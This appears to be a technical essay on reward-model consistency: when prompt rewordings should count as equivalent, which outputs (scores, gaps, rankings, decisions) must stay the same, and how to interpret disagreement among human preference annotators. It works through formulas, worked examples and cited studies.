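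Some of these were plainly mistakes, such as "What is the color of the sun?" and the same question spelled with "colour". But the rule also counted "When do people usually get married?" as a duplicate of "Why do people get married?", and a question about whether hamsters can eat carrots as a duplicate of one about honey. Either someone mislabeled a link in those chains, or small differences between linked questions added up.

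Transitivity is still a decent rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues used it to infer more than 114,000 new duplicate pairs, and training on the enlarged data raised accuracy on the original test pairs from 90.4 to 90.6 percent. It becomes dangerous when a method treats it as exact and lets chains run without limit. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that work with images and text, does this by putting two answers in the same group whenever a chain of two-way entailments connects them. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) still assumes transitivity within a group, but it compares each new answer with a single representative of each group, so no two members can be more than two steps apart.

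One remedy for reward models is a tolerance that grows with distance. Write Δ(x) for the score gap between two fixed responses under prompt x, and d(x, x′) for the distance in meaning between two prompts. The requirement becomes

|Δ(x) − Δ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where L is the largest change allowed per unit of distance. Suppose each step in the chain has length 1 and L is 0.5. The gap may then change by 0.5 between neighbors and by 2.0 between A and E, and every number in the table satisfies this. The earlier invented example does not, if "Name" and "Identify" are one step apart, because its gap moves by 1.5. A change of spelling can have distance 0, which brings back exact equality where it is harmless. The weak point is d itself, since the similarity scores above are poor measures of distance in meaning. Human ratings would be better but cost more.

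The other remedy is to use classes with explicit boundaries. The developer picks a reference prompt, lists the changes allowed, and compares every rewording with the reference instead of with the previous rewording. The class around A might include B but not C. This boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but C's scores may still equal A's, though they no longer have to. The classes must not overlap, because if B also had its own class that included C, A and C would again need equal scores.

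Explicit classes are easier to apply and are better for changes that cannot accumulate, such as spelling and punctuation. A tolerance makes more sense for freer paraphrases, as long as the developer has a believable measure of the distance between prompts.

### A procedure

In practice, the developer should begin by writing down what may vary and what may not. Yu and colleagues' rules for factual questions are a useful core. A paraphrase may change the phrasing and sentence structure, but it must not add conditions or alter entities, times, places, numbers or relationships. Prompts for a reward model need a few more rules:

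| Feature | May it vary? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Yes | "colour" for "color" |
| Syntax | Yes | "Can you name two…" for "Name two…" |
| Synonyms | Yes, compared with the original prompt | "Identify" for "Name", but not "a few" for "two" |
| Language | Yes, if the responses are translated too | A Spanish prompt with Spanish responses |
| Audience | No | Adding "I have never used Linux before" |
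| Length | No | Adding "in one sentence" |
| Format | No | Adding "as a table" |
| Stakes | No | Adding "I have to decide this for a patient tonight" |

Translating a prompt without translating the responses can change which of the two responses is better, because a person who writes in Spanish will usually want an answer in Spanish.

People should then check a sample of the rewordings, with at least three annotators for each pair, as Yu and colleagues had. A graded scale is more informative than a yes or no. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes a six-level scale that separates pairs that only share a topic from pairs where some key information differs. The annotators should also see both prompts with the same two responses and say whether the difference in wording should change which response is better. Even if they approve every pair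 in a random sample of 100, about 3 percent of all pairs could still be bad.

The developer should check a separate sample of the pairs on which the reward model's ranking flipped, because rewordings that change the meaning are more common there. Suppose that 5 percent of rewordings change the meaning, and that the ranking flips on 60 percent of those and on 5 percent of the rest. Then 39 percent of all flips come from rewordings that changed the meaning. The share can be higher when a program keeps rewriting until the ranking flips, because each round is another chance for the meaning to change. The paraphrasing method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does this for up to 15 rounds.

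## Choosing which output must stay the same

A developer who has decided that two prompts are equivalent still has to choose which output of the reward model should be the same for both. Rewording a prompt can raise every response's score without changing the ranking, or reorder the lower-ranked responses while the top one stays first. Whether these changes do harm depends on how the developer uses the scores.

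### Four standards

Here x and x′ denote two equivalent prompts. Suppose a reward model, given the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean.", scores "Dolphin and shark." at 1.4, the list of sharks, whales and dolphins at 0.4, and the one-word answer "Dolphin." at −0.6. The last column of the table gives invented scores for the same three responses, in the same order, under the "Identify" wording. The scores in each row meet that row's standard but not the stricter ones above it.

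| Standard | Requirement | Scores under "Identify" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | r(x, y) = r(x′, y) for every response y | 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 |
| Equal score gaps | r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂) for every pair | 0.6, −0.4, −1.4 |
| Equal order | r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) exactly when r(x′, y₁) > r(x′, y₂) | 0.9, 0.6, −1.0 |
| Equal decision | The developer does the same thing under x and x′, such as showing the user the same top response | 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 |

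Two equivalent prompts give the same score gaps between responses exactly when their scores differ by at most a constant offset. If one response's score changes, every other score must change by the same amount to keep the gaps equal. In the second row, this offset is −0.8.

Equal preference probabilities also belong in the second row, at least under the Bradley–Terry model, because the predicted probability always rises with the reward gap. In the third row, the short response still scores higher than the list, but the predicted probability of choosing it falls from 73 to 57 percent.

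The fourth standard is looser than the third only because a developer checks particular sets of responses. If the top response matched for every possible set, including every pair, the whole order would match. A test on sets of four is therefore weak evidence about whether the top response will stay the same when the same reward model picks from 64.

In practice, rewording a prompt can change scores without changing rankings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested several wordings of the grading instructions given to language models that grade other models' answers. The wording changed the scores substantially but seemed to have little effect on agreement with human judgments. Whether it also changed the ranking of the four models under evaluation depended on the task. When the judge graded the correctness of answers to reading questions, models changed position in 43.3 percent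 of the comparisons between wordings.

### What preference labels can determine

Pairwise training cannot deliver equal scores, because the Bradley–Terry loss ignores prompt offsets. If c(x) is the offset added to every score for prompt x, the gap in the loss is

[r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

A developer could set c to 0 for the "Name" prompt and 50 for the "Identify" prompt without changing how well the reward model fits the labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because c(x) cancels in those too.

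Regression on ratings does constrain c(x). Suppose a prompt has several rated responses, and let eⱼ be the score of response j minus its rating, with average ē. After adding c to all the scores, the average squared error is

average of (eⱼ + c)² = average of (eⱼ − ē)² + (ē + c)².

The first term on the right doesn't contain c. The second is smallest when c = −ē, which makes the average score for the prompt equal to its average rating. This fixes the offset only for prompts with ratings. If annotators rated responses to the "Name" prompt but not to the "Identify" one, the offset for "Identify" depends on how the reward model generalizes.

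Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether such an ambiguity matters. They write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce with unlimited samples, and g(R) for the result the developer wants to compute from R. The data are good enough for the purpose if, for any two reward functions,

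f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, reward functions that fit the data equally well must all lead to the same result. Here the data are preference probabilities for pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they cannot separate r(x, y) from r(x, y) + c(x). The test then gives these answers for common uses of a reward model:

| Use | What must match between equivalent prompts | Do same-prompt labels determine it? |
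|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Top response | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | Score gaps | Yes, if the Bradley–Terry model holds |
| Reinforcement learning with scores normalized within each prompt | Score gaps, up to a common scale | Yes, on the same condition |
| Filtering responses to many prompts by score | Scores | No |
| Accepting responses above a fixed cut-off | Scores | No |

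Skalse and colleagues prove a more favorable result for comparisons between whole sequences of actions, which may begin in different situations. These comparisons determine a sequence's total reward except for one constant, which is the same for every starting point. If each prompt is a starting point, the equivalent would be asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. Ordinary preference labels compare only answers to the same prompt, so they leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

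We can infer the size of the reward gap between two responses from preference labels only because annotators sometimes pick the worse response, and do so more often when the two are close. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Requiring reward gaps to stay the same across equivalent prompts therefore relies on an assumption about annotators that is mostly unnecessary if only the ranking of responses must stay the same.

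### Uses that compare responses to one prompt

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because developers use it to find good responses, not to predict how annotators vote. This is correct for best-of-n sampling, where cubing every score would change the gaps between scores but not which response is selected.

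A developer who needs only the order of responses to a prompt should measure only that order, because statistics pooled across prompts can mislead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the top-scoring response gave only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help choose between responses to one prompt. Ties were another problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons.

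The same thing can happen when a developer compares scores before and after a rewording. In Landesberg's data, 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts. Suppose a rewording kept each prompt's average score but replaced the differences between its responses' scores with random ones of the same size. The old and new scores would still have a correlation of 0.74, even though the new rankings of each prompt's responses would be random.

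Reinforcement learning needs more than the order. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the best possible language model in closed form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes response y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

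π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β).

An offset that depends only on the prompt cancels in the last factor, but the gap between the two scores remains. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model writes only two responses, equally often. If the better one scores 1.0 higher, the trained model writes it 88 percent of the time. If it scores 0.3 higher, the trained model writes it 65 percent of the time. A reward model that gave these two gaps under equivalent prompts would rank the responses in the same order, as the standard requires, but would still train the language model to behave differently. Sun and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't extend to this kind of training.

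Although an offset doesn't change the best possible language model, it can make training less stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the training signal can become very noisy unless the algorithm subtracts some baseline from the scores. One common remedy is to sample a group of responses to each prompt, subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation, as group relative policy optimization does. For scores of 1.4, 0.4 and −0.6, this gives about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Lowering all three scores by 0.8 or doubling them gives exactly the same result. Equivalent prompts therefore send the same training signal whenever

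r(x′, y) = a · r(x, y) + c, with a greater than 0,

which is looser than equal gaps but stricter than equal order.

This normalization makes small ranking flips more harmful. With two responses, the normalized scores are always +1 and −1, whether the original gap was 3 or 0.01. If a rewording moves the gap from 0.01 to −0.01, the output of the formula with the penalty hardly changes, but the two normalized scores swap, which fully reverses the training signal. Larger groups have the same problem when all their scores are close.

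Some decisions use the gap between two responses' scores directly. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to responses in real conversations, and tested how often it picked the better of two responses. About half of the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and the model's accuracy on those was 87 percent. A developer could accept the model's choices on those pairs and send the rest to a person. But if rewording the prompt changes the gap, it can also change which pairs a person sees, even if the order of the two responses stays the same.

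### Uses that compare scores across prompts

Suppose two responses score 2 and 1 under one wording, and 5 and 4 under an equivalent wording. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the predicted preference is the same. Best-of-n sampling picks the same response, and either form of reinforcement learning described above gets the same signal. But if the developer keeps only responses that score above 3, both responses fail under the first wording and pass under the second.

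Ranking the four scores together is no better. If the developer keeps the top half of the pool, only the two responses under the second wording remain. This keeps the worse response, with a score of 4, and drops the better response to the same question under the first wording, with a score of 2.

A cut-off also disrupts the ranking of the four standards. Equal scores still guarantee equal decisions, but equal gaps and equal order do not. Decisions can also stay the same when the order changes. If two responses scored 2 and 1 under one wording and 1 and 2 under the other, a cut-off above 2 would reject both responses each time.

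*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for uses such as blocking unsafe responses. This step converts scores into probabilities that match how often responses are acceptable. It is good advice, but a single conversion curve for all prompts cannot fix an inconsistency between wordings. If a response scores 2 under one wording and 5 under another, a curve that converts 2 to 40 percent and 5 to 90 percent still gives that response two different probabilities.

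Cut-offs also often transfer poorly from one dataset to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the prompts in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, to choose cut-offs that kept 30 percent of responses. For five of the six reward models they tested, these cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent of responses on the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on the related dataset HelpSteer2.

Offsets need not be random in practice. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each prompt from each of five language models and averaged each set's scores. They then tried to predict these averages from the prompt alone, using a linear function of an encoder's vector for the prompt. For one reward model trained on pairs, the predictions accounted for 46 to 59 percent of the variation in average scores across new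 prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. In theory, arbitrary offsets could have made this prediction impossible.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each may push reward models toward a single scale. Responses such as refusals may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would link the scales of different prompts. But an average score reflects the quality of the responses as well as the prompt's offset, and language models answer some kinds of prompts better than others, so a predictable average is only weak evidence that equivalent prompts have equal offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar test on six reward models with different responses, and their predictions accounted for only 7 to 31 percent of the variation.

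The more reliable way to get comparable scores is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues propose. The loss on such a label contains c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the offsets no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues also prove that these labels would be more accurate on average, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But the proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the difference in quality. People may find it harder to compare a list of sea animals with a poem than with another list, even if the poem is much better.

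Bradley–Terry scores for separate search queries have the same problem. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) takes a different approach to it, using a shared set of yes-or-no criteria. If each criterion is equally hard to meet for every query, the answers for a document place it on a scale common to all queries.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, without using pairs. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction, and WildReward learned to predict the level on a scale from 1 to 4. To test scores across prompts, they took 948 responses from other conversations, each with a positive or negative reaction from the user. They measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, whichever conversations the two came from. WildReward did significantly better on this test than reward models trained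 on pairs.

This is a direct test of comparability, but it favors WildReward. The reactions in the test came from the same collection of conversations as WildReward's training data and were labeled in a similar way, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with that kind of label. It did not have this advantage on HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used WildReward to select the top 30 percent of responses from that dataset, and those responses had an average human rating of 3.24 on a scale from 0 to 4. The responses selected by the six reward models in their main comparison, three of them trained on pairs, averaged 3.20 to 3.33.

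### Selecting training data from many prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built Poolwise to measure how well a reward model selects from a pool of responses to many prompts. It keeps a fixed share of the pool by score, then checks the kept responses against human ratings or another outside measure of quality. It separately reports accuracy within prompts.

In their main training experiment, they split the regression loss into the two terms derived above. The first covers errors in the score differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second is the squared difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating. They trained otherwise matched reward models in three ways: with both terms, with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and without the second term. Each version was trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, from five random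 starting points.

On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models without the second term picked the better of two responses to the same prompt slightly more often, with an accuracy of 0.761 against 0.753. But when each model kept its top 30 percent of all responses, people had rated the responses kept by the models with correct averages higher, by an average of 0.118 points over those kept by the models without the second term and 0.111 points over those kept by the models with shuffled averages. Results were similar for the smaller models.

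The comparison with the shuffled version is more informative, because it shows that the benefit comes from having the right average for each prompt, not just any target. All three versions used training settings tuned for the full regression loss in an earlier search, which may have helped the version with correct averages. But poor settings are unlikely to explain why the version without averages did better within prompts and worse across them.

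A second experiment changed the scores of existing reward models without retraining them. Two small language models together wrote 12 reference responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of these references from the score of every rated response. This leaves all rankings within prompts unchanged and removes most of the differences in score level between prompts.

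The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. For comparison, random selection gives an average of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves gives 3.73. The largest loss was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model in the Rufus-Air recipe. Subtracting the averages replaced half of its selection. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65 and the ones they replaced had 3.31, so the average over the whole selection fell by half the difference, or 0.33.

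Nobody has shown that better selection leads to better language models in this case, though it should. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data selected with and without the subtraction, and two judges preferred neither result. However, both trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from. The training had barely any detectable effect, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

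### Matching offsets only between equivalent prompts

Subtracting each prompt's average score removes inconsistent offsets, but it also removes real differences in average response quality between prompts. Scores of 2 and 1 for one prompt and 5 and 4 for another would both become 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve scores of 3.9 and 3.7, and two answers to a hard one deserve 1.4 and 0.8. After subtraction, the first pair becomes 0.1 and −0.1, and the second becomes 0.3 and −0.3. A developer who keeps the top two answers would now discard the one that deserved 3.7 and keep the one that deserved 1.4.

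The Poolwise results fit this explanation. After subtraction, the reward models selected 29 to 102 fewer of their 454 responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst. Subtracting only part of the average was no better. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the share to subtract on half of the prompts, the best share was almost always zero.

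Reward models may still exaggerate the differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, these differences made up 45 to 65 percent of the variance in reward scores, but only 26 percent of the variance in human ratings. Noisy ratings explain some of that gap, because annotators' random errors add to the variance within prompts. Correcting for this raises the human figure to between 32 and 55 percent, depending on how reliable the annotators were. The differences in reward scores between prompts probably reflect partly real differences in quality and partly errors, and subtracting each prompt's average score removes both.

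A developer who needs comparable scores should therefore ask for

c(x) = c(x′) when x and x′ are equivalent,

and leave the offsets of other prompts free to differ. To check this, the developer can score one fixed set of responses under both wordings and compare the averages. The set has to be the same for both. If a language model writes new responses for each wording, one average may be higher simply because those responses are better.

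The correction is also simple if the developer knows which prompts are equivalent. The developer subtracts each wording's average score from the scores under that wording, then adds the average over all the wordings in the group. For the scores above, the two averages are 1.5 and 4.5 and the group average is 3, so the responses score 3.5 and 2.5 under either wording. With a cut-off of 3, the better response now passes and the worse one fails. The correction preserves differences in average score between this question and others.

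This correction moves all the scores for a wording together, so it cannot undo a ranking flip. It also cannot show whether 3 is the right level for the group, because the true average quality might be 1.5 or 4.5. Determining the right level requires ratings or some other label that compares responses across prompts.

For most reward models, the offsets between wordings may be fairly small. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paraphrased prompts and kept the responses fixed, the changes in score accounted for 1 to 5 percent of the total variance in the seven reward models they report, or roughly a tenth to a fifth of the overall spread in standard deviations. Changes of this size rarely affect whether a response far from the cut-off passes, but they can easily do so for one close to it.

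## Finding out what disagreement in the labels means

Annotators comparing the same two responses often disagree, and a developer has to know why before deciding how closely a reward model should follow their labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted conflicting labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and in about 39 percent of pairs some annotators preferred one response and others the other. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, the figure was 24 percent. Both counts leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

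Even a modest error rate could produce figures this high. Suppose one response in each pair is better and each annotator independently picks it 90 percent of the time. Four annotators would then all agree on 66 percent of pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) and conflict on the other 34 percent. Three annotators would conflict on 27 percent. So we can't tell from the frequency of conflicts whether they come from label noise (labels that differ from what the annotator would choose on careful reflection) or persistent disagreement (differences between annotators that remain when each answers again).

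### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues think most conflicts come from differences in taste. They read 100 conflicting pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes, and three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have more than one cause. The main ones were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
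| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| A choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described what the server is good at, and the other started acting like one. Both responses follow from reasonable readings of the request.

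The classification describes the responses better than it explains why people chose as they did. Two responses nearly always differ in length, but seeing that difference doesn't show whether it decided anyone's choice. The same annotator might choose the longer response today and the shorter one tomorrow.

Agreement also varies by topic. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and they agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Taste probably matters more in the arts, but the paired reports there may also have been closer in quality.

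### Ties

Some labels name a preferred response even though both responses received the same score. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports ties in several popular preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, 17.0 percent of pairs were tied. Ties also made up 12.1 percent of a version of the dataset that names a winner for every pair. In one of those ties, the prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses say she was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred. In a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, people voted for a tie 29.4 percent of the time.

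How often people declare a tie depends partly on the instructions. *HREF* (2024) reserved ties for responses that were indistinguishable in quality, and 4.9 percent of its labels were ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offered "about the same" as the middle of five options, and people chose it in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18 percent. The responses being compared also differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

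Ordinary Bradley–Terry training widens the score gap in favor of the named winner, even if the pair was a tie. Guo and colleagues add a threshold t to the model. If Δ is the score gap in favor of A, the chance that someone prefers A is σ(Δ − t), the chance that they prefer B is σ(−Δ − t), and the rest is the chance of a tie. With t = 0.5 and equal scores, this gives 38 percent for each response and 24 percent for a tie. Under this model, training on a tied pair pulls the gap toward zero. Guo and colleagues used it to train language models directly, but note it would also work for a reward model.

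### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose 100 annotators each choose once between two responses, and each response gets 50 votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that we can't explain the split from such labels, however many we collect.

They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Each annotator has an average answer, m, taken over the answers they would give if they could face the same comparison many times afresh. The aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m over all annotators. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across annotators, so it is zero if they all have the same m. Annotators have no preference with frequency α.

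Many datasets force a choice, so Saravanan and colleagues assume that an undecided annotator flips a fair coin. The coin gives +1 and −1 equally often, which averages to 0, so the average label is still μ. The share of labels for A is therefore

(1 + μ) / 2.

With only two possible labels and one label per anonymous annotator, this share is all that the data can determine. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so a developer can learn μ from the labels but not the other two. Three very different groups of annotators would all split 50–50:

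| Annotators | Forced choice, one label each | Same annotator asked twice | With a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random from one occasion to the next | 50–50 | Half change their answer | Nobody uses it |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50–50 | Nobody changes | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody prefers either response | 50–50 | Half change their answer | Everyone uses it |

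To tell all three groups apart, a developer needs to ask people twice and offer a "no preference" option. Asking twice identifies only the stable split in the middle row, and the "no preference" option identifies only the undecided group.

Uneven splits are just as ambiguous. If 70 percent choose A, μ is 0.4, and Saravanan and colleagues' result allows α to be anything from 0 to 0.6 and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. The split could come from 70 percent of annotators always preferring A and 30 percent always preferring B, or from 40 percent always preferring A and the other 60 percent flipping coins.

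### Asking the same annotator twice

To measure persistent disagreement, a developer compares how often two annotators disagree with how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. The product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the chance of disagreement is (1 − average product) / 2. For two different annotators the average product is μ². For one annotator who answers twice it is m², averaged over annotators. This gives

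disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²) / 2

disagreement on repeats = (1 − average of m²) / 2

The difference between the two rates is (average of m² − μ²) / 2, which is τ / 2.

If 70 percent choose A, two annotators disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If annotators who answer twice change their answer 30 percent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.30), or 0.24. It would be 0 if all the disagreement were noise and 0.84 if nobody changed their answer.

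A τ of 0.24 can occur whether or not some annotators prefer B. The annotators above, of whom 40 percent always choose A and 60 percent flip coins, would produce the same rates. Allowing for rounding, so would a group in which 80 percent of annotators choose A 82 percent of the time and the other 20 percent choose it 21 percent of the time. A "no preference" option would help distinguish these cases, because the coin flippers would use it.

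The method depends on two assumptions. If undecided annotators don't flip a fair coin, even the aggregate preference becomes uncertain. For example, if nobody has a preference but 70 percent choose the longer response out of habit, the labels show a clear majority anyway. A habit of choosing the response on the left is easier to deal with, because putting the responses in a fresh random order each time turns the habit into a fair coin. If the order stayed the same, an annotator with this habit would give the same answer twice and seem to have a firm preference, and if it were reversed, the annotator would always switch and seem to have none.

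The other assumption is that an annotator's two answers are independent, apart from reflecting the same underlying preference. This assumption fails if annotators remember their first answer. Suppose the disagreement is all noise, but annotators copy their first answer from memory a third of the time. The disagreement on repeats falls from 42 to 28 percent, and the formula gives a τ of 0.28 when the true value is 0.

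Showing annotators their earlier choice in a repeat study would be worse. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose between responses and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as if it were the chosen one. People failed to report 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. Some may have trusted the page because it showed only one response, but a reminder of an earlier choice could easily influence the second answer in the same way.

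Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated annotators who satisfied both assumptions, with 512 one-time labels per pair, far more than real datasets have. In one simulation, the task was to decide whether each of 360 pairs called for averaging out noise, modeling individuals or asking for more information. Their formula calls for about 20,000 repeats per pair to get all 360 right with 95 percent confidence. The formula is conservative, but diagnosing individual pairs is clearly impractical.

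A developer can instead average both disagreement rates over many pairs, such as all the creative writing prompts. Twice the difference between the two averages is the average persistent disagreement for that kind of prompt. Counting disagreements between different people directly is important when each pair has few annotators, because estimating μ² by squaring the average of n labels makes τ too small by (1 − μ²) / n on average. With four annotators and a 70–30 split, that error is 0.21, nearly as large as the 0.24 in the example.

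### Evidence from real repeats

Popular preference datasets rarely include a second judgment of the same pair by the same person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

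The two rates in the formula have to come from the same pairs and the same kind of annotators. If a developer combined the 0.32 rate with the 71.4 percent agreement among experts on research reports, the formula would give 2 × (0.286 − 0.32), or about −0.07, which is impossible for a variance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't supply both rates, because each person judged answers to their own questions, written with their own personal information.

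*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both how consistent annotators were with themselves and how well they agreed with each other, though for ratings of how similar two responses are, not for preferences. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Stable differences between annotators would produce this pattern, although one point is a large difference on a five-point scale.

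Other repeats look much more like noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, where a person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the 44 cases don't show how often annotators rate without a real opinion.

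### Extending the method to rewordings

Repeats can also help show whether rewording a prompt changes people's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The researchers attribute these differences to the wording.

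But PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so some of these people might have changed their ratings just as much on an identical prompt. The prompts also may not be equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask how to manipulate the boron levels in a nuclear reactor, but one aims to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and the other to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Both requests are dangerous, but the second could sound like an engineering problem to someone who doesn't know about reactors.

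Exact repeats make it possible to subtract the ordinary noise. The following extension is not in Saravanan and colleagues' paper, and nobody appears to have tried it on real annotators, but it uses the same algebra and the same assumptions. Each annotator compares the same two responses under both wordings of the prompt. Annotators also repeat the comparison with the wording unchanged, half of them under each wording. Let m and m′ be an annotator's average answers under the two wordings. Then

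disagreement across wordings = average of (1 − m·m′) / 2

disagreement on exact repeats = average of (2 − m² − m′²) / 4

where the second line averages the repeat rates for the two wordings. Subtracting it from the first leaves

average of (m − m′)² / 4.

The average of (m − m′)² is zero only if no annotator's average answer depends on the wording. Suppose annotators disagree with themselves 33 percent of the time across wordings and 30 percent of the time on exact repeats. The average is then 4 × 0.03, or 0.12. This could mean that the rewording moves everyone's chance of choosing A by about 17 percentage points, or that 3 percent of annotators completely reverse their preference and the rest don't change.

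One-time labels from anonymous annotators could fail to show this effect. If the rewording makes half the annotators more likely to choose A and the other half less likely by the same amount, the share choosing A could be 70 percent under either wording. A reward model that predicts the average annotator should give the same prediction for both, even though the wording affects individual annotators' choices.

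Memory is a bigger problem here than in the original method, because people recognize an identical prompt more easily than a reworded one. If annotators copied their earlier answer on just one exact repeat in eleven, and never on a reworded one, this alone would lower the disagreement rate on exact repeats from 33 to 30 percent and produce the whole effect. A delay of several days, filled with plenty of other comparisons, should help. A developer also needs about 1,900 comparisons of each kind for a difference of 3 points to be twice its standard error, or more if each annotator contributes many.

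If the difference is close to zero for a type of rewording, the developer has good evidence that annotators treat the prompts as equivalent for the responses in the study. A reward model that ranks those responses differently when the prompt is reworded is probably making a mistake. If the difference is clearly positive, the developer still has to find out whether annotators would stand by their different answers after seeing both prompts together.

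### What to do about each kind of disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues suggest a simple rule. If annotators often have no preference, the developer should gather more information or avoid choosing. Otherwise, if persistent disagreement is high, the developer should model individuals. If neither is true, the remaining disagreement is noise, and the developer should average it out.

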